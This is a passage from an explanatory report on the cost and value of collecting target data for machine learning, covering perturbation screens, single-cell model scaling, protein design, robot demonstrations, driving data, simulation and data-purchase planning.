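A gene-perturbation screen measures how cells respond when researchers disable or activate one gene at a time. In the version called Perturb-seq, they deliver thousands of different genetic "guides" into a pool of cells, and each guide directs a molecular tool to one gene. They later isolate the cells and sequence the RNA in each one, which shows which guide the cell received and how active its other genes are. The measurement destroys the cell, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and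 after the change. Instead, they compare the average of many perturbed cells with that of many untouched ones, and each such average is one usable data point.

*PerturbPlan*, a framework for designing these experiments, gives prices for 2025. The consumables for preparing about 320,000 cells cost $27,510, or $0.086 per cell, and sequencing costs $0.374 per million reads. At an assumed 20,000 reads per cell, the total is about 9 cents per cell. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) includes a large screen with about 100 cells per perturbation, which puts the cost of one data point at about $9. A laboratory can't buy a single data point at that price, though, because most of the cost is for kits that cover a whole run.

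The cost also grows with each new cell type and each combination of genes tested. Xaira Therapeutics' *X Cell* (2026) describes a training dataset of 25.6 million perturbed cells from seven contexts, meaning cell types or cell states. The dataset covers about 91,000 perturbation-context pairs, with 280 cells for each. At the 2025 prices, it would cost about $2.4 million in consumables and sequencing, and an eighth context with 10,000 perturbations would add about $260,000. Testing every pair of genes from a set of 1,000, at 100 cells per pair, would cost about $4.7 million in a single context. These figures exclude staff, equipment and failed runs.

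Prices may fall. *Perturb-Multimodal*, which describes screens in intact tissue, calculates that a newer kit could prepare 2.56 million cells for less than 1 cent each. Sequencing would then make up a large share of the cost.

Spending more money can't make cells respond faster. In their own drug experiments, Li, You and colleagues let the cells rest for one or two days and then treated them for three or four, so each experiment took four to six days before sequencing could begin.

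A protein-ligand structure shows where a small molecule (the ligand) sits in a protein. To obtain one, a laboratory must produce and purify the protein and bind the ligand to it. It then grows a crystal to examine with X-rays, or freezes the sample and images it with an electron microscope. If the protein does not crystallise or the ligand does not stay in place, the work may not produce a structure.

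A binding assay measures how tightly a molecule attaches to a protein. When the molecule is present at concentration $c$, the share of protein that has bound it is

$$\frac{c}{c + K_d},$$

where $K_d$ is the concentration at which half the protein is occupied. Estimating $K_d$ requires measurements at several concentrations. An activity assay measures what the molecule does to the protein or the cell, which can differ from how tightly it binds.

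If a laboratory already has the molecule, it pays only for the assay. A new molecule must also be synthesized, which can take up to six months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI Agents in Drug Discovery*. Data from the target distribution is therefore most expensive for unfamiliar chemistry, where a model is most likely to need it.

### The dispute over single-cell models

A single-cell foundation model is a neural network trained on the gene activity of many cells before being used for a particular task, such as identifying cell types. In *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity on single-cell foundation model performance*, DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested how the size and diversity of the pre-training data affect performance. They pre-trained 400 models using a corpus of 22.2 million cells, then ran 6,400 experiments, both with and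 without fine-tuning. Performance tended to level off with a fraction of the data in current training sets. They found no clear data scaling law and advise developers to balance model capacity, data and computing power instead of increasing all three.

Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) replied in August 2026 with *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*. They argue that studies which add data without also varying model size can mistake a limit on capacity for a limit on data. To separate the two, they trained models with 1.3 to 83.9 million parameters on between 38 million and 362 million cells, and kept the mix of cell types and tissues fixed. Their models convert each cell's activity across 18,080 genes into eight tokens and learn to predict the next token. The 22 results fit the law

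$$L(N,D) = 2.90 + \frac{20{,}500}{N^{0.81}} + \frac{4{,}280}{D^{0.57}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of cells processed. It predicted four further runs to within 0.5%.

The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The table shows how many cells a model has to process before the two are equal. Beyond that point, limited model size adds more to the loss than limited data does.

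| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Cells at which limited data adds the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 million | 0.227 | 32 million |
| 4.43 million | 0.085 | 180 million |
| 20.5 million | 0.025 | 1.6 billion |
| 83.9 million | 0.008 | 12 billion |

The formula gives the smallest model a loss of 3.33 with 38 million cells, 3.18 with 362 million, and 3.13 with unlimited cells. The largest model reaches 3.11 with only 38 million cells, so the smallest model could not match it with any amount of data. Someone who saw only the smallest model's curve might mistake that model's limit for a sign that data had stopped helping.

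This explains why the curve levels off where it does, but not why additional data would stop helping. Sharipov and colleagues say that a small model lacks the capacity to use more data. But their formula adds the two terms, so going from 38 million to 362 million cells lowers the loss by 0.15 for every model. That is a third of the smallest model's reducible loss and 70% of the largest model's, which makes the smallest model's curve look flatter on a logarithmic plot.

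The formula also probably does not explain the plateau that DenAdel and colleagues found. Their whole corpus was smaller than the smallest dataset used to fit the formula, and at that scale the formula predicts that loss is still falling steeply. Doubling the data from 11 million to 22 million cells would lower it by about 0.13, whatever the size of the model. The comparison is rough because the model types differ, and because DenAdel and colleagues measured task performance while Sharipov and colleagues fitted pre-training loss. Both results could hold if lowering the loss stops improving task performance. Chen, Schmidt and Henao (2026) found something similar in *Assessing scale and predictive diversity in models for single-cell transcriptomics*, where more pre-training data made their models better at predicting hidden genes but did not consistently improve other tasks.

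The law is also difficult to use for deciding whether to buy more cells, because $D$ counts every cell the model processes, including repeats. The largest run processed 1.01 billion cells from a training pool of about 160 million, or about six passes. Runs with more data also trained for longer, so the exponent of 0.57 mixes the benefit of new cells with the benefit of more training. A laboratory that already has a large atlas may get part of the improvement by training longer on the cells it has.

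Both larger models and more data reduced pre-training loss. Under the fitted law, a tenfold increase in computing power should go toward about 3.9 times as many cells and 2.6 times as many parameters. At the prices assumed earlier for Barnett's language models, training the largest model on 362 million cells would cost about 3 dollars. Small models rarely use a processor as efficiently as this figure implies, but even at several times the price, training would cost about as much as a few data points from a screen.

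### Better source loss with worse target loss

Sharipov and colleagues want to fine-tune their model to predict the effects of perturbations, but they have not yet reported results. They tracked the loss on unperturbed cells from the dataset they plan to use. It fell sharply for the first few hundred steps, then rose for the rest of training and ended above its starting point, while the loss on ordinary held-out cells kept falling. They saw the same pattern at every model size and amount of data.

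They suggest that the model increasingly fit the broad mixture of tissues and studies at the expense of the narrower set of cell lines in the target data. Error on hydrogen compounds rose in a similar way as models trained on more materials without hydrogen. For the cell data, neither a larger model nor more cells from the same mixture removed the problem. A laboratory could stop training when the loss on its own unperturbed cells is lowest, which requires no perturbation data. But nobody has yet shown that the model at that point is also the best one to fine-tune.

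Scaling also has little room to improve the generated cells. For a model with 4.43 million parameters, the average activity profile of generated cells had a correlation of 0.960 with that of real cells of the same type. A second sample of real cells, passed through the same compression, scored 0.964, so even a much lower loss could hardly improve this measure. The measure also does not show how cells respond to an intervention.

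### Predicting unseen perturbations

Neither side of the dispute tested how scale affects predictions for perturbations that the model has not seen, but other studies have compared existing models on that task. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, found that none of the five foundation models and two other deep learning models they tested beat deliberately simple methods at predicting the effects of changing one or two genes. On *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets, existing methods did about as well as predicting the average of all perturbed cells, regardless of which gene had changed.

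For a pair of genes $A$ and $B$, a simple method adds the two separate effects:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0).$$

Here $y_0$ is the average activity of a gene in unperturbed cells, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its averages after each separate perturbation. The method does not learn interactions, so if a model fails to beat it, the result is not evidence that the model can predict them.

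Li, You and colleagues compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and explained why such models can look better than they are. In most datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95, but a high correlation can be misleading because most genes barely respond to a perturbation. If 200 genes out of 20,000 change, a model that predicts no change is correct for 99% of genes. A better test is whether the model identifies the genes that changed. Most methods failed this test in several datasets, while PerturbNet, which predicts a whole population of cells instead of only their average, recovered an average of 56% of the strongest changes.

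Some of this shortfall therefore comes from the training method, and fixing it may not require more data or a larger model. Fine-tuned foundation models tended to predict responses close to the average for the whole dataset. The predictions of one such model, scGPT, moved closer to that average the longer it trained.

Better predictions for gene combinations seem to require a different kind of data. When the training data included the separate effects of both genes, adding those effects often worked better than more complex models. More measurements of single genes would improve the estimates of $y_A$ and $y_B$, but they can't show how a particular pair's effect differs from the sum. Learning that requires measuring at least some pairs, though a laboratory that can choose informative pairs need not test them all.

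Transfer to a new cell type was the hardest task, and no method did well consistently. Prediction was usually easier when the old and new cells were similar, but not always. In one dataset of drug responses, transfer was poor even though the cell types were similar. In another dataset, which measured how immune cells from different species responded to a bacterial molecule, transfer was good despite large differences between the cells, because their immune responses were similar. Comparing untreated cells costs little but can't reveal whether the response to treatment has changed. Garg and colleagues proved the same limit for unlabelled inputs in general.

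Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale* that the main problem is too little coverage of biological contexts. They compared perturbations that appeared in many contexts in their model's training data with perturbations that appeared in few, at matched numbers of cells. According to Sharipov and colleagues, the model recovered the perturbations with many contexts significantly better, while the number of cells alone was only weakly related to performance. A buyer who can afford 1,000 cells per perturbation might therefore do better to spread them over several cell types than to measure all of them in one.

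### The case for scaling perturbation models

The strongest evidence for scale comes from a model trained on perturbed cells. *X-Cell* (2026) reports that perturbation prediction follows a power law with an exponent matching that of language models. The largest version of the model has 4.9 billion parameters. The paper also reports that the model made useful predictions in contexts absent from its training, including T cells from several human donors, and did up to five times as well as earlier models on some measures.

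These results suggest that such models can generalise at least to some extent. But the training collection included cells related to the new contexts, among them a T-cell leukaemia line and stem cells. Sharipov and colleagues also point out that the power law describes training loss. By their reading of X-Cell's appendix, the correlation for genes that changed stopped improving at around 1.6 billion parameters, and X-Cell's developers attributed this to too little diversity in the data.

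The X-Cell results therefore support training a larger model once enough perturbation data exists, but they do not show that data from ordinary cells can replace perturbation data. *Evaluating the learnability of single-cell large language models on multiple tasks* found that pre-training two foundation models on large datasets of ordinary cells helped considerably with naming cell types but only a little with predicting perturbations.

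Arc Institute, a research organisation that develops two such models, makes a narrower claim for targeted data in *Stack* (2026). It says that its State model improves within an experimental setting as users generate more data there. This is a developer's statement about its own product, but it fits the other evidence. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats the wider question as open, because foundation models do better on some measures than on others.

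A direct test would fine-tune each model in Sharipov and colleagues' grid on the same perturbation data and measure its error on unseen genes and cell types. If larger models with more pre-training needed fewer perturbations to reach the same error, general scaling would be replacing experiments. Li, You and colleagues propose that such tests include new cell types both similar to and distant from those in the training data, with some in each group that respond like the training cell types and some that respond differently. Otherwise, a model could pass because every new cell type happened to respond like an old one.

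### Finding cells in microscope images

In image analysis, a few new labels can cost much less. A segmentation model outlines each cell in a microscope image, and it is trained on images that people have already outlined. In *UCell*, Kuang, Scalon and Yu (2026) built models that reuse the same layers many times and have about 15 million and 26 million parameters. On test images like the training data, the larger model was about as accurate as Cellpose-SAM, which has 308 million parameters and started from a model pre-trained on natural images.

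All five models tested failed on MUSC, an unfamiliar set of images. Accuracy was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real cells found with the share of marked objects that really are cells. Cellpose-SAM and an older model with only 13 million parameters scored highest, at about 27. Cellpose-SAM found 71% of the cells, but only 17% of the objects it marked were correct.

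Size made no visible difference between those two models, so the problem was more likely a lack of data from images of this kind. Kuang and colleagues attribute UCell's mistakes on MUSC to unfamiliar cell features and confusing backgrounds. They report that fine-tuning on one or a few labelled images adapted UCell to several new datasets. It is therefore worth it for a biologist with a new microscope to spend an afternoon outlining cells before paying for a larger model.

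### Proteins and drug molecules

An average success rate can hide the same kind of failure in models that predict protein-ligand structures. A common standard counts a prediction as correct when the ligand's atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of binding sites that resemble its training data and 20% of those that don't. If four fifths of the test sites are familiar, its overall score is 68%, but a chemist working on an unfamiliar site should expect 20%. A fair test therefore groups cases by how similar both the site and the ligand are to the training data.

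A low score on unfamiliar sites alone doesn't show that new structures are the best use of money. A laboratory could check by training the model on a few structures of the new kind and testing it on others of that kind. If its success rate rises, the model lacked such data. If not, the model may be unable to use the new structures, or it may need more of them.

For drug molecules, the large errors on rare property values in Antoniuk and colleagues' benchmark are a reason for caution. Those values came from calculations, so a real assay could also introduce concept shift.

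Protein language models, which learn from the sequences of natural proteins, can score a mutation without any laboratory measurement. They compare the probability of the altered protein with that of the original:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{p(\text{mutant})}{p(\text{original})}.$$

A high score means that the mutant looks more like the proteins that evolution has kept. The score can be a good guide to whether a protein still folds and works, but it is a poorer guide to properties that evolution did not select for, such as activity in an industrial solvent. A larger model may predict natural sequences more accurately without ranking mutants any better for those properties.

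The benefit of measuring a small set of variants depends on what is wrong with the score. If the score ranks the variants correctly, a few measurements are enough to set a cut-off, as in Reeve and colleagues' example of medical records. If the ranking is wrong, the model has to learn a new relation, which takes more measurements, spread over the kinds of mutation the buyer plans to use.

Design can succeed with a much less accurate model than prediction requires. In zero-shot design, a model proposes proteins or molecules for a target without any measurements of designs against that target. The laboratory then tests a batch and needs only one that works. If each design independently has a probability $h$ of working, the chance of at least one success among $n$ designs is

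$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

With a hit rate of 10%, a batch of 20 designs has an 88% chance of containing at least one success. With a hit rate of 1%, the chance is 18%, and about 300 designs are needed to reach 95%. For targets with a high hit rate, a model trained only on general data can therefore make a large targeted experiment unnecessary, although testing the batch is itself a small targeted experiment.

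Hit rates averaged over many targets can make a new target look easier than it is. Suppose half of all targets have a hit rate of 20% and the other half have a hit rate of zero. The average is 10%, but a batch of 20 designs would contain at least one hit for only 49% of targets, compared with 88% if every target had a 10% hit rate. Ordering more designs for the other half would not help, because the model produces no working designs for them. A buyer should therefore ask how many targets the design method produced at least one hit for, and whether any of those targets resemble the new one.

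## Robots and vehicles that learn from physical data

A robot arm usually learns a household or factory task by imitation. A person demonstrates the task many times, often by steering the arm remotely (teleoperation), and a neural network called a policy learns to choose the movements the person would have made. A policy trained in only one kitchen often fails in another, where the lighting, furniture and objects look different. To fix this, someone has to go to more kitchens and record demonstrations there. Cars record huge amounts of ordinary driving, but the recordings rarely include the dangerous situations that matter most.

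### What a demonstration costs

Most of the cost of collecting robot demonstrations is labour. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a vendor's guide, puts operators' wages at $20 to $35 an hour in mid-cost American cities and up to $50 in San Francisco or New York, plus 30% to 40% for benefits and payroll taxes. EAI2's *Robot Data Collection Methods 2026* estimates one to five minutes per demonstration, including the time to put everything back for the next attempt. Labour therefore costs about 40 cents to $6 per demonstration. For example, a three-minute demonstration at $40 an hour costs $2.

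The arm also wears out, which adds to the cost of each demonstration. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Tracking Matters* spreads the price of a $50,000 arm over three years, which comes to $1.12 per demonstration at 40 demonstrations a day. At the 100 to 300 a day that EAI2 expects, it would be 15 to 45 cents. Cameras, a work table and a safety enclosure add roughly $2,500 to $15,500 per station. These are all rough trade estimates.

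AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, employs 200 operators in a Shanghai data factory that runs 17 hours a day. The website Live in the Future estimates their wages at $5.3 million a year, assuming that they earn $6 an hour and that every operator works all 17 hours. If the operators are split into two shifts, the total is about half that.

These prices are for a station that stays in one place, and moving between places seems to cost much more. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes DROID, a robot dataset for which 50 people took 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes, or seven hours per person. At $40 an hour, the recorded time would cost only $14,000, so most of the effort probably went into transport, setup and failed attempts.

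### New rooms and repeated demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes separately varied the numbers of places, objects and demonstrations. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry from room to room without a robot. One task was to grasp a bottle, tip it into a mug and set it on a coaster, and another was to place a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers trained policies on 1 to 32 objects, places, or pairs that each combined a new object with a new place, then tested the policies on unseen ones. Testers scored each step without knowing which policy was running.

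The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law. Fitting the published scores gives these exponents:

| What varied in training | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places, with one object | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Places and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

At an exponent of 0.70, doubling the number of objects removes 38% of the shortfall. The exponents are uncertain because each comes from only six policies, with about 40 trials per policy.

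More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With eight rooms and about 54 demonstrations in each, the pouring policy scored 73%. Doubling the demonstrations in those rooms gave 69%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Spreading the same total number of demonstrations across 16 rooms gave 87%.

Demonstrations in a new room help more than extra ones in the same room, because those all share the same lighting, table and background. The hundredth demonstration in one room may show another way to reach for the bottle, but it doesn't show how other rooms look. The policy can also keep relying on clues that exist only in that room, such as a shadow beside the mug.

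Estimating an average shows the same effect. If results vary between rooms with variance $v_r$ and between demonstrations within a room with variance $v_d$, then $M$ rooms with $K$ demonstrations each leave an expected squared error of

$$\frac{v_r}{M} + \frac{v_d}{MK}.$$

Only new rooms reduce the first term. With invented values of $v_r = 1$ and $v_d = 5$, eight rooms with 50 demonstrations each give an error of 0.1375. Spreading another 100 demonstrations over those rooms lowers the error to 0.1350, but adding one new room with 50 demonstrations lowers it to 0.1222.

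The best number of demonstrations per room depends on the cost of getting there. If a new room costs $F$ and a demonstration costs $c$, the error for a given budget is lowest at

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{F\,v_d}{c\,v_r}}.$$

If each demonstration costs $2, $K$ is 50 when moving a robot to a new room costs $1,000, and 7 when carrying a gripper there costs $20. Portable equipment therefore lowers the cost of each room and makes it sensible to move on after fewer demonstrations.

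The researchers recommend about 32 places with a different object in each, and 50 demonstrations per place. Policies trained on 32 such place-object pairs succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks in eight unseen places. The success rate for pouring ranged from 40% to 100% across individual places. Four people collected all the data for two of the tasks in one afternoon. If they each worked for five hours at $40 an hour, the 3,200 demonstrations cost about $800 in labour, or 25 cents each. A score of 99% on the mouse task would require 1,191 places, 37 times as many, according to the researchers' fitted law.

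This targeted data was sufficient only because the policy started from DINOv2, a vision network pre-trained on a large general image collection. With the same pouring demonstrations, the policy scored 90% with the pre-trained network and 3% with one trained from scratch. Scores also rose with the size of the pre-trained network, from 66% for the smallest to 90% for the largest. Enlarging the part of the policy that generates movements did not help. So for this task, general scaling of the vision network made the demonstrations useful, but the policy still needed them.

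*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a wider range of tasks improved transfer more than additional demonstrations of each task. But using several kinds of robot was unnecessary, and using several operators could do harm because they worked at different speeds. A buyer can test which differences matter with the method in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* by Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025). They measure how performance changes as they add data on each factor, then spend the budget on the factors that matter most.

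### General robot models

A general robot model learns from many tasks and often from many kinds of robot, along with web images and text or videos of people at work. Its developers hope it will need little or no new data in an unfamiliar home or factory. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing power, but adds that controlled studies are still rare.

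For *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing household tasks in around 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and labels that break a task into steps. In three real homes that were not in the training data, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers scored each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed.

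They also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Average performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one whose training data included the test homes themselves. When the researchers left out the broad data, even a model trained on data from the test homes did much worse.

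Experiments that removed individual data sources showed that data from other robots improved performance on the household tasks. Web data made no significant difference to those tasks, but it helped the robot find unfamiliar kinds of objects when someone asked for them by name. This is plausible, since web images show what many objects look like but contain no robot movements.

Developers make broader claims for later models. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model Physical Intelligence released in April 2026 can follow instructions in unseen environments and fold laundry with a robot for which it had no training examples of that task. Physical Intelligence says that simply merging data from many robots, people and earlier policies did not work well, so it added more context to the instructions that accompany each example. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like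 generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training recipe more than the architecture. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering a service that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data, so it evidently still expects some customers to need target data.

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the Californian company Generalist, reports a much larger dataset of 270,000 hours of manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company's *GEN-1* claims that one hour of robot data per task gave an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models achieved 64%. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* claims 83% success on short tasks after five minutes of data for each, and 59% after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

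If these figures are right, broad pre-training greatly reduces the target data a new task needs. But none of them comes from an outside laboratory, and the companies chose the tasks, the test conditions and the results to publish. An outside tester would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time. According to The Robot Report, Generalist itself warns that some uses require more than 99%.

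GEN-0's scaling law is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because it predicts the error in the robot's next movement rather than its success at the task, and a lower error doesn't always mean more success. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a less resource-intensive way of fine-tuning the vision network gave a lower movement error than full fine-tuning (0.0049 against 0.006), but the robot scored 72%, compared with 90% after full fine-tuning.

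A collection of that size is worth its cost only if enough tasks share it. At $40 an hour, recording 270,000 hours would cost about $11 million in wages. If it saved 100 hours of demonstrations per task, an invented figure, the hours saved would match the hours recorded after 2,700 tasks. A company that sells a model to thousands of customers could reach that number, but a factory with three tasks would do better to record its own demonstrations or rent someone else's model.

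Pooling data from more kinds of robot is not always the best way to scale. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that policies pre-trained on its dataset, from one hardware platform, did 30% better than those trained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 kinds of robot. The dataset's makers ran this comparison themselves, but the result fits the finding that variety in robots matters less than variety in tasks.

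Video of people also adds variety. Amirian and colleagues, who work for a data company, released 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people wearing phones on their heads in their own workplaces and homes. They count 15,548 environments, about 28 times the number of scenes in DROID. Such video contains no robot commands, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper, so it is source data for a robot, although it may show the same places where the robot will work. Several studies that Amirian and colleagues review found that training on such video together with a small amount of robot data improved performance in new scenes.

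*Moneyball for Physical AI*, an essay on the blog praxiscurrents, argues that robots already earning money will supply less useful data than people expect, although collecting it could in principle add almost no cost. The essay's reason is that today's robots can work profitably only where little changes, so they mostly record the same movements again. It offers no measurements of this, but the room experiments suggest that such repetition adds little.

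### Driving data and rare events

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has far more driving data than any robotics laboratory has recordings of robot arms. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

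The driving models' prediction loss fell as a power law in computing power, but the curve flattened enough that adding a constant to the formula improved the fit. The constant may reflect the unpredictability of traffic, or the limited variety and detail of the data. The best use of ten times more computing power was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving models need relatively more data.

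Baniodeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to follow a route and let each one drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures decreased as pre-training grew. This is better evidence for general scaling than prediction loss alone. However, the drives were simulated, and the researchers tested too few sizes to establish a power law for failures.

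They also compared the value of two kinds of driving data. A demonstrated mile records how Waymo's own car moved under a human driver, while an observed mile records only the other road users around it. Ten observed miles were worth two to three demonstrated ones, so demonstrated miles are the better buy only if they cost less than about 3.3 to 5 times as much per mile. Waymo's cars recorded both kinds, so miles from other companies' cars or roadside cameras may be worth less.

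This exchange rate is for average driving, most of which is uneventful, such as driving straight. If a child runs into the road once in a million miles, the whole Waymo dataset would contain five or six examples. At the average speed in the data, recording one more would take about 80,000 hours of driving, or $3.2 million in wages at $40 an hour. The new example may also differ from the earlier ones in speed, visibility or road layout.

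Searching existing recordings costs much less than making new ones. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues studied how driving models improve with more data, using 4 million demonstrations from 23 kinds of scenario, about 30,000 hours in total. According to Baniodeh and colleagues' summary, the models' predictions of recorded drives and their driving when in control both improved as a power law with more data, and increasing the share of rare scenarios brought significant further gains. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the same work as showing that adding rare scenarios is more effective than adding randomly chosen ones. A buyer with a large archive should therefore search it for rare scenarios before paying for more ordinary driving data.

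But mining can't find an event that no car has recorded, and each new kind of event is harder to find than the last. A model trained on too many emergencies may also overestimate how often they occur and brake for no reason, so the developer has to check it on ordinary driving as well.

### Simulation as a substitute

A simulator can produce data on a rare crash or a new kitchen for little more than the price of computing time. If the physics is well known, as it is for the geometry of a camera image or the path of a rigid arm through empty space, the simulated data is close to real target data. An engineer can vary the camera's position or the height of a table and compute the correct result for each case.

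Variety in simulated data helps for the same reason as variety in real data. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) trains an artificial hand in simulation. Adding rooms to the training data substantially improved grasping in unseen rooms. Adding objects improved grasping of unseen objects, though the gains shrank after about 75 training objects. Adding both helped more than adding either alone.

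Repeating similar demonstrations is no more useful in simulation than in a real room. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) found that for many single tasks in simulation, success did not rise steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. *WorldToken* (2026) had better results in a simulated kitchen, where 58 times more data raised success rates by 33 to 39 percentage points. But the error in predicted movements fell slowly as data grew, with power-law exponents of only about 0.15 to 0.21. The simulator makes new demonstrations by transforming a fixed set of human ones, which may limit how much each new demonstration adds.

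Contact is harder to simulate because small errors in friction or softness can change the outcome. A two-fingered gripper can lift an object of weight $W$ only if each finger presses with a force of at least $W/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. A half-kilogram bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.5, 4.9 newtons per finger is enough, and a policy might learn to use 6 newtons to be safe. If the real bottle is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, each finger must press with 8.2 newtons, so the robot will drop the bottle every time. This is a concept shift, since the same grip on the same bottle has a different result.

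A million more simulated grasps with the wrong friction would not help, but a few real ones would expose the error. The engineer could also train the policy on every value of $\mu$ down to 0.2. The policy would then have to press with 12 newtons when it can't tell how slippery the bottle is, and that much force might crush a paper cup. If the policy trains first in simulation and then on real grasps, the transfer gap limits the benefit of more simulation.

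Human behaviour is even harder to simulate, because nobody has equations for it. Waymo's simulator replays recorded road users and adds simulated ones that learned to imitate them. A replayed driver can't react, so if the model brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind may run into it. The simulated drivers can react, but they learned from recordings that contain few emergencies, so their reactions are probably least realistic in the rare events that developers most want to simulate. If developers use the same simulated drivers for training and testing, the model can adapt to the drivers' unrealistic reactions and still pass the test. Some tests therefore need real recordings of rare events, even if all the training examples of those events are simulated.

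## Tests of methods for choosing which data to collect

After deciding to pay for new data, a buyer must still choose how much to collect, which source to buy it from, and which experiment to run next. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions separately, and their methods rely on different assumptions about how the source and target distributions differ.

### How much to collect

The usual way to decide how much data to collect is to train a model on subsets of the existing data, fit a power law to its scores, and extend the curve to the target score. A small error in the curve can cause a large error in the estimated amount. For example, an image classifier needed 900,000 ImageNet photographs to reach 67% accuracy, but two fitted curves that were less than 6% off at that size gave estimates of 580,000 and 3 million.

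That example comes from a group based mainly at the chip maker Nvidia. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, proposed a method called learn-optimize-collect, and Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2025) extended it in a journal article with the same title. The buyer sets a target score, a deadline and a penalty for missing the target, then proceeds as follows:

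1. Train the model on subsets of the existing data and record the scores.
2. Resample those scores 500 times, fit a power law to each resample, and calculate how much data each curve implies. Together, the 500 answers give a probability $F(q)$ that $q$ examples will be enough.
3. Plan the purchases for all remaining rounds so that the expected cost is as low as possible.
4. Make only the next purchase, retrain the model, and start again if the score is still too low.

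With a price $c$ per example, a penalty $P$, and a plan to own $q_t$ examples after round $t$, the expected cost over $T$ rounds is

$$c\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t-q_{t-1})\,\bigl(1-F(q_{t-1})\bigr) + P\,\bigl(1-F(q_T)\bigr).$$

The buyer pays for a round only if the previous rounds were not enough, and pays the penalty only if all the rounds together were not enough.

Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the problem with a startup that has five years to build an object detector for vehicles. The company loses $1,000,000 if the detector scores below 95%. A real image costs $5 and a synthetic one $1. To add invented numbers, suppose the fitted curves imply that the detector needs either 60,000 real images, with a standard deviation of 15,000, or 300,000 synthetic images, with a standard deviation of 150,000. Either way, the images needed would cost $300,000 on average.

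If the company can place only one order and the requirement follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best amount is

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{P}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}},$$

provided that the penalty is large enough to make collecting worthwhile at all.

| Plan | Images | Average spending on images | Chance of missing the target | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
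| Real, one order for the average requirement | 60,000 | $300,000 | 50% | $800,000 |
| Real, best single order | 87,400 | $437,000 | 3.4% | $471,000 |
| Synthetic, best single order | 510,000 | $510,000 | 8.1% | $591,000 |
| Real, up to five yearly orders | 49,000 to 105,000 | $336,000 | 0.1% | $337,000 |

The synthetic plan costs $120,000 more than the best single order of real images because the number of synthetic images needed is less certain, so the company has to buy a larger safety margin. If there is a 20% chance that a transfer gap prevents any number of synthetic images from reaching the target score, the expected cost of the best synthetic plan rises to about $772,000. Learn-optimize-collect leaves out this possibility because it assumes that some finite amount of data will be enough.

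Yearly orders save money because the company can stop as soon as the detector is good enough. The plan in the last row brings the total to 49,000 images in the first year, then to 60,000, 71,000, 83,000 and finally 105,000 if necessary. On average, this plan takes 2.6 years instead of one. If the company loses more than about $86,000 in sales for each extra year, a single large order is better.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets, using learning curves from real training runs to simulate the purchases. On average, it roughly halved the chance of missing the target compared with extending the power law. On ImageNet, the method missed 37% of the targets with a single order and 2% with five rounds, compared with 99% and 56% for extending the power law. But it sometimes overspent. On a set of driving scenes, single orders that met the target cost about three times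 the minimum.

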